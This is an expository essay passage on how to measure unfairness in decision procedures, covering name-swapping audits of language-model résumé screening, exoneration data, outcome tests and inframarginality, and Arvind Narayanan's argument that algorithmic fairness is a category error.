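Auditing a language model is much faster, because the experimenter can change the name thousands of times in an afternoon. The results so far are mixed. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description. Women's names were favored in only 11% of the tests. But *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had chatbots score about 361,000 résumés, and women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower ones. The differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

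Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 occupations, and swapped the names so that each résumé appeared under both a man's name and a woman's. The models picked the woman about 57% of the time. They also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, although that position is arbitrary.

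Newer models have replaced most of the models in these audits, so the numbers date quickly. The audits' disagreement about the direction of bias is more informative. Ranking texts by similarity and asking a chatbot for a judgement are different procedures, so an employer can't infer how one treats women from an audit of the other.

Name-swapping audits detect only the effect of the name itself, as Arnold and colleagues point out for race. Suppose a program ignores names but rejects everyone with a gap in their employment, along with a fifth of everyone else. If 10% of able men and 30% of able women have such a gap, the program rejects 28% of able men and 44% of able women. An audit that changed only the name would find no difference. Such audits are also hard to run in a courtroom, where the judge sees the defendant.

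### Wrongful convictions that come to light

DNA or a confession sometimes clears a prisoner years after conviction. These exonerations are the closest thing to direct evidence of who deserved what, and Di Bello and colleagues cite them as suggesting that courts falsely convict Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants.

*Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022) examined about 3,200 cases in the National Registry of Exonerations. Black people made up 53% of those exonerated but under 14% of the American population. The report estimated that Black people convicted of murder were about 80% more likely to be innocent than other people convicted of murder.

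Neither figure is a false positive rate, because the registry doesn't list the innocent defendants who went free. A comparison with the whole population is also affected by everything that brings innocent people to trial, such as heavier policing. A comparison with other convicted people measures differences in predictive values, and these differed between the sexes in the court that tried 10,000 people even though its error rates were equal.

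Exonerations also depend on somebody finding the mistake. Suppose courts wrongly convict 100 men and 100 women, and lawyers later clear ten of the men and four of the women. Judging by exonerations alone, men would then seem two and a half times as likely as women to be wrongly convicted.

Something like this may well happen. Fewer than one in ten people on the registry are women, and roughly seven in ten of their cases involved no crime, a much higher share than among men. A typical case is a mother convicted of killing a child who died of illness or an accident. DNA can clear a man by identifying the real rapist, but it is little help when no crime occurred. We can therefore learn from the registry that women's wrongful convictions tend to be of a different kind from men's, but very little about whether an innocent woman on trial is less likely to be convicted than an innocent man.

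### Success rates among the people selected

Outcome tests examine only the people a procedure selected, because results exist for them. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker. If a judge is prejudiced against women, he will release only very safe women, so released women should commit less misconduct than released men. Likewise, if an employer demands more of women than of men, the women it hires should do better than the men.

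This test is attractive because nobody has to estimate what rejected people would have done. But it can give the wrong answer when risk is distributed differently within each group. Suppose two judges each consider 100 women and 100 men, and assess everyone's risk perfectly.

| | Even-handed judge | Judge who is harsher on women |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of the women | 60 at 5%, 40 at 50% | 50 at 20%, 30 at 25%, 20 at 60% |
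| Risks of the men | 60 at 25%, 40 at 50% | 60 at 5%, 20 at 30%, 20 at 60% |
| Highest risk the judge accepts | 30% for everybody | 20% for women, 30% for men |
| Misconduct among released women | 5% | 20% |
| Misconduct among released men | 25% | 11% |

A judge's standard shows only in cases close to the cutoff for release, but the average misconduct rate among released people also includes people who were never close to it. This average therefore wrongly makes the even-handed judge look prejudiced against women and the harsh one look soft on them. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

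The remedy is to look at borderline cases, which *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) did by comparing judges of different leniency. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 17 of them do. Releasing ten more people led to three more cases of misconduct, so the misconduct rate among borderline defendants is about 30%. If that rate is higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, the judges have been taking bigger risks on white defendants.

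That calculation assumes the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus ten more people. Kolesár and colleagues note that this assumption often fails statistical tests and conflicts with evidence from courts where several judges rule on the same case. Judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as how much danger to accept. The New York estimate of the release gap doesn't depend on this assumption.

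Even a perfect test of borderline cases can miss unfairness between groups. The even-handed judge above applies one standard to everybody, yet releases 74% of the women who would behave and 69% of the men who would. Among those who would misbehave, he releases 13% of the women and 43% of the men. Arnold and colleagues make the same point about bail, where a judge can treat borderline defendants of both races alike and still release one race more often than the other among defendants with the same misconduct potential.

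These difficulties are hard to avoid when comparing women and men. ProPublica found that women with high COMPAS scores were less likely to reoffend than men with high scores. This is in effect an outcome test, and it is good evidence that the same label meant a lower risk for women. But some of the difference could be because more of the men had scores near the top of the range, so the finding can't by itself establish that the program held women to a stricter standard.

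### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that even if researchers overcame all these problems and could measure an algorithm's error rates exactly, they would still have learned little about whether people were better or worse off. He argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In his view, it is a category error to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair, because fairness belongs to the whole system of decision-making, including the officials who use the algorithm and their institution.

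His best example is Kentucky, where a risk assessment for bail ended up helping white defendants more than Black ones. According to research by Megan Stevenson, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the tool by becoming more lenient, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas responded less. It was not because the tool and the judges differed in racial bias. Within a county, both races gained about equally. Suppose the tool led rural judges to release 15 more defendants in every 100 and urban judges to release 5 more. If 70% of white defendants but only 20% of Black defendants lived in rural counties, white release rates would rise by 12 points and Black ones by 7, a difference nobody could have predicted from the tool's error rates.

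Hiring tools raise a different objection. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product can predict who will be good at the job. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one program gave the same candidate a much higher score. A program that picked applicants at random would have equal error rates for men and women but would still waste everyone's time. Narayanan thinks such tools also demean the people who must perform for them, mostly applicants for low-paid work in shops and call centres. Comparing groups within one company's procedure can't detect that burden, because applicants for the company's better-paid jobs never face the procedure.

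He also argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, it would still be an open question whether a state may lock people up for crimes they haven't committed yet. He thinks the focus on gaps has crowded out questions like this one, and questions about whether people can appeal.

Much of this is right, but it is a stronger objection to testing algorithms in isolation than to comparing equally deserving people. In Kentucky, the procedure consists of the tool, the judges and the bail system together. The New York study measures actual releases, so its results already include the effects of how judges use the information they receive. Applying the same method to Kentucky before and after the reform could detect a change in the statewide gap in releases between harmless Black and white defendants, but explaining that change would require comparing counties.

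The complaint about useless hiring tools is also compatible with the test, because the test doesn't measure quality. An employer needs separate evidence that a tool works, and it is fair to blame vendors who present a passed test as that evidence.

The objection is stronger where nobody agrees on J. One of Narayanan's examples is Amazon's free same-day delivery. In 2016 the company chose which neighbourhoods to serve based on cost, and Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to be covered. No obvious fact about a person makes them deserve same-day delivery. The right comparison depends on whether willingness to pay for it justifies the difference or everyone in a city has an equal claim to it. Narayanan thinks the public should settle such questions through politics and cannot settle them by choosing a statistic.

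He doesn't want to abandon the comparison. In their textbook, he, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt treat equal error rates as a meaningful diagnostic, which can alert people that a system may be discriminating, but never as a constraint for programmers to satisfy. The automated interview shows why this is a sensible use of the test. A developer trying to equalize the program's error rates, as measured against the supervisors' ratings, would find them already equal and change nothing, and the program would go on rejecting 200 of the 500 able women. An investigator who treated the equal rates only as a clue could still listen to some of the interviews.
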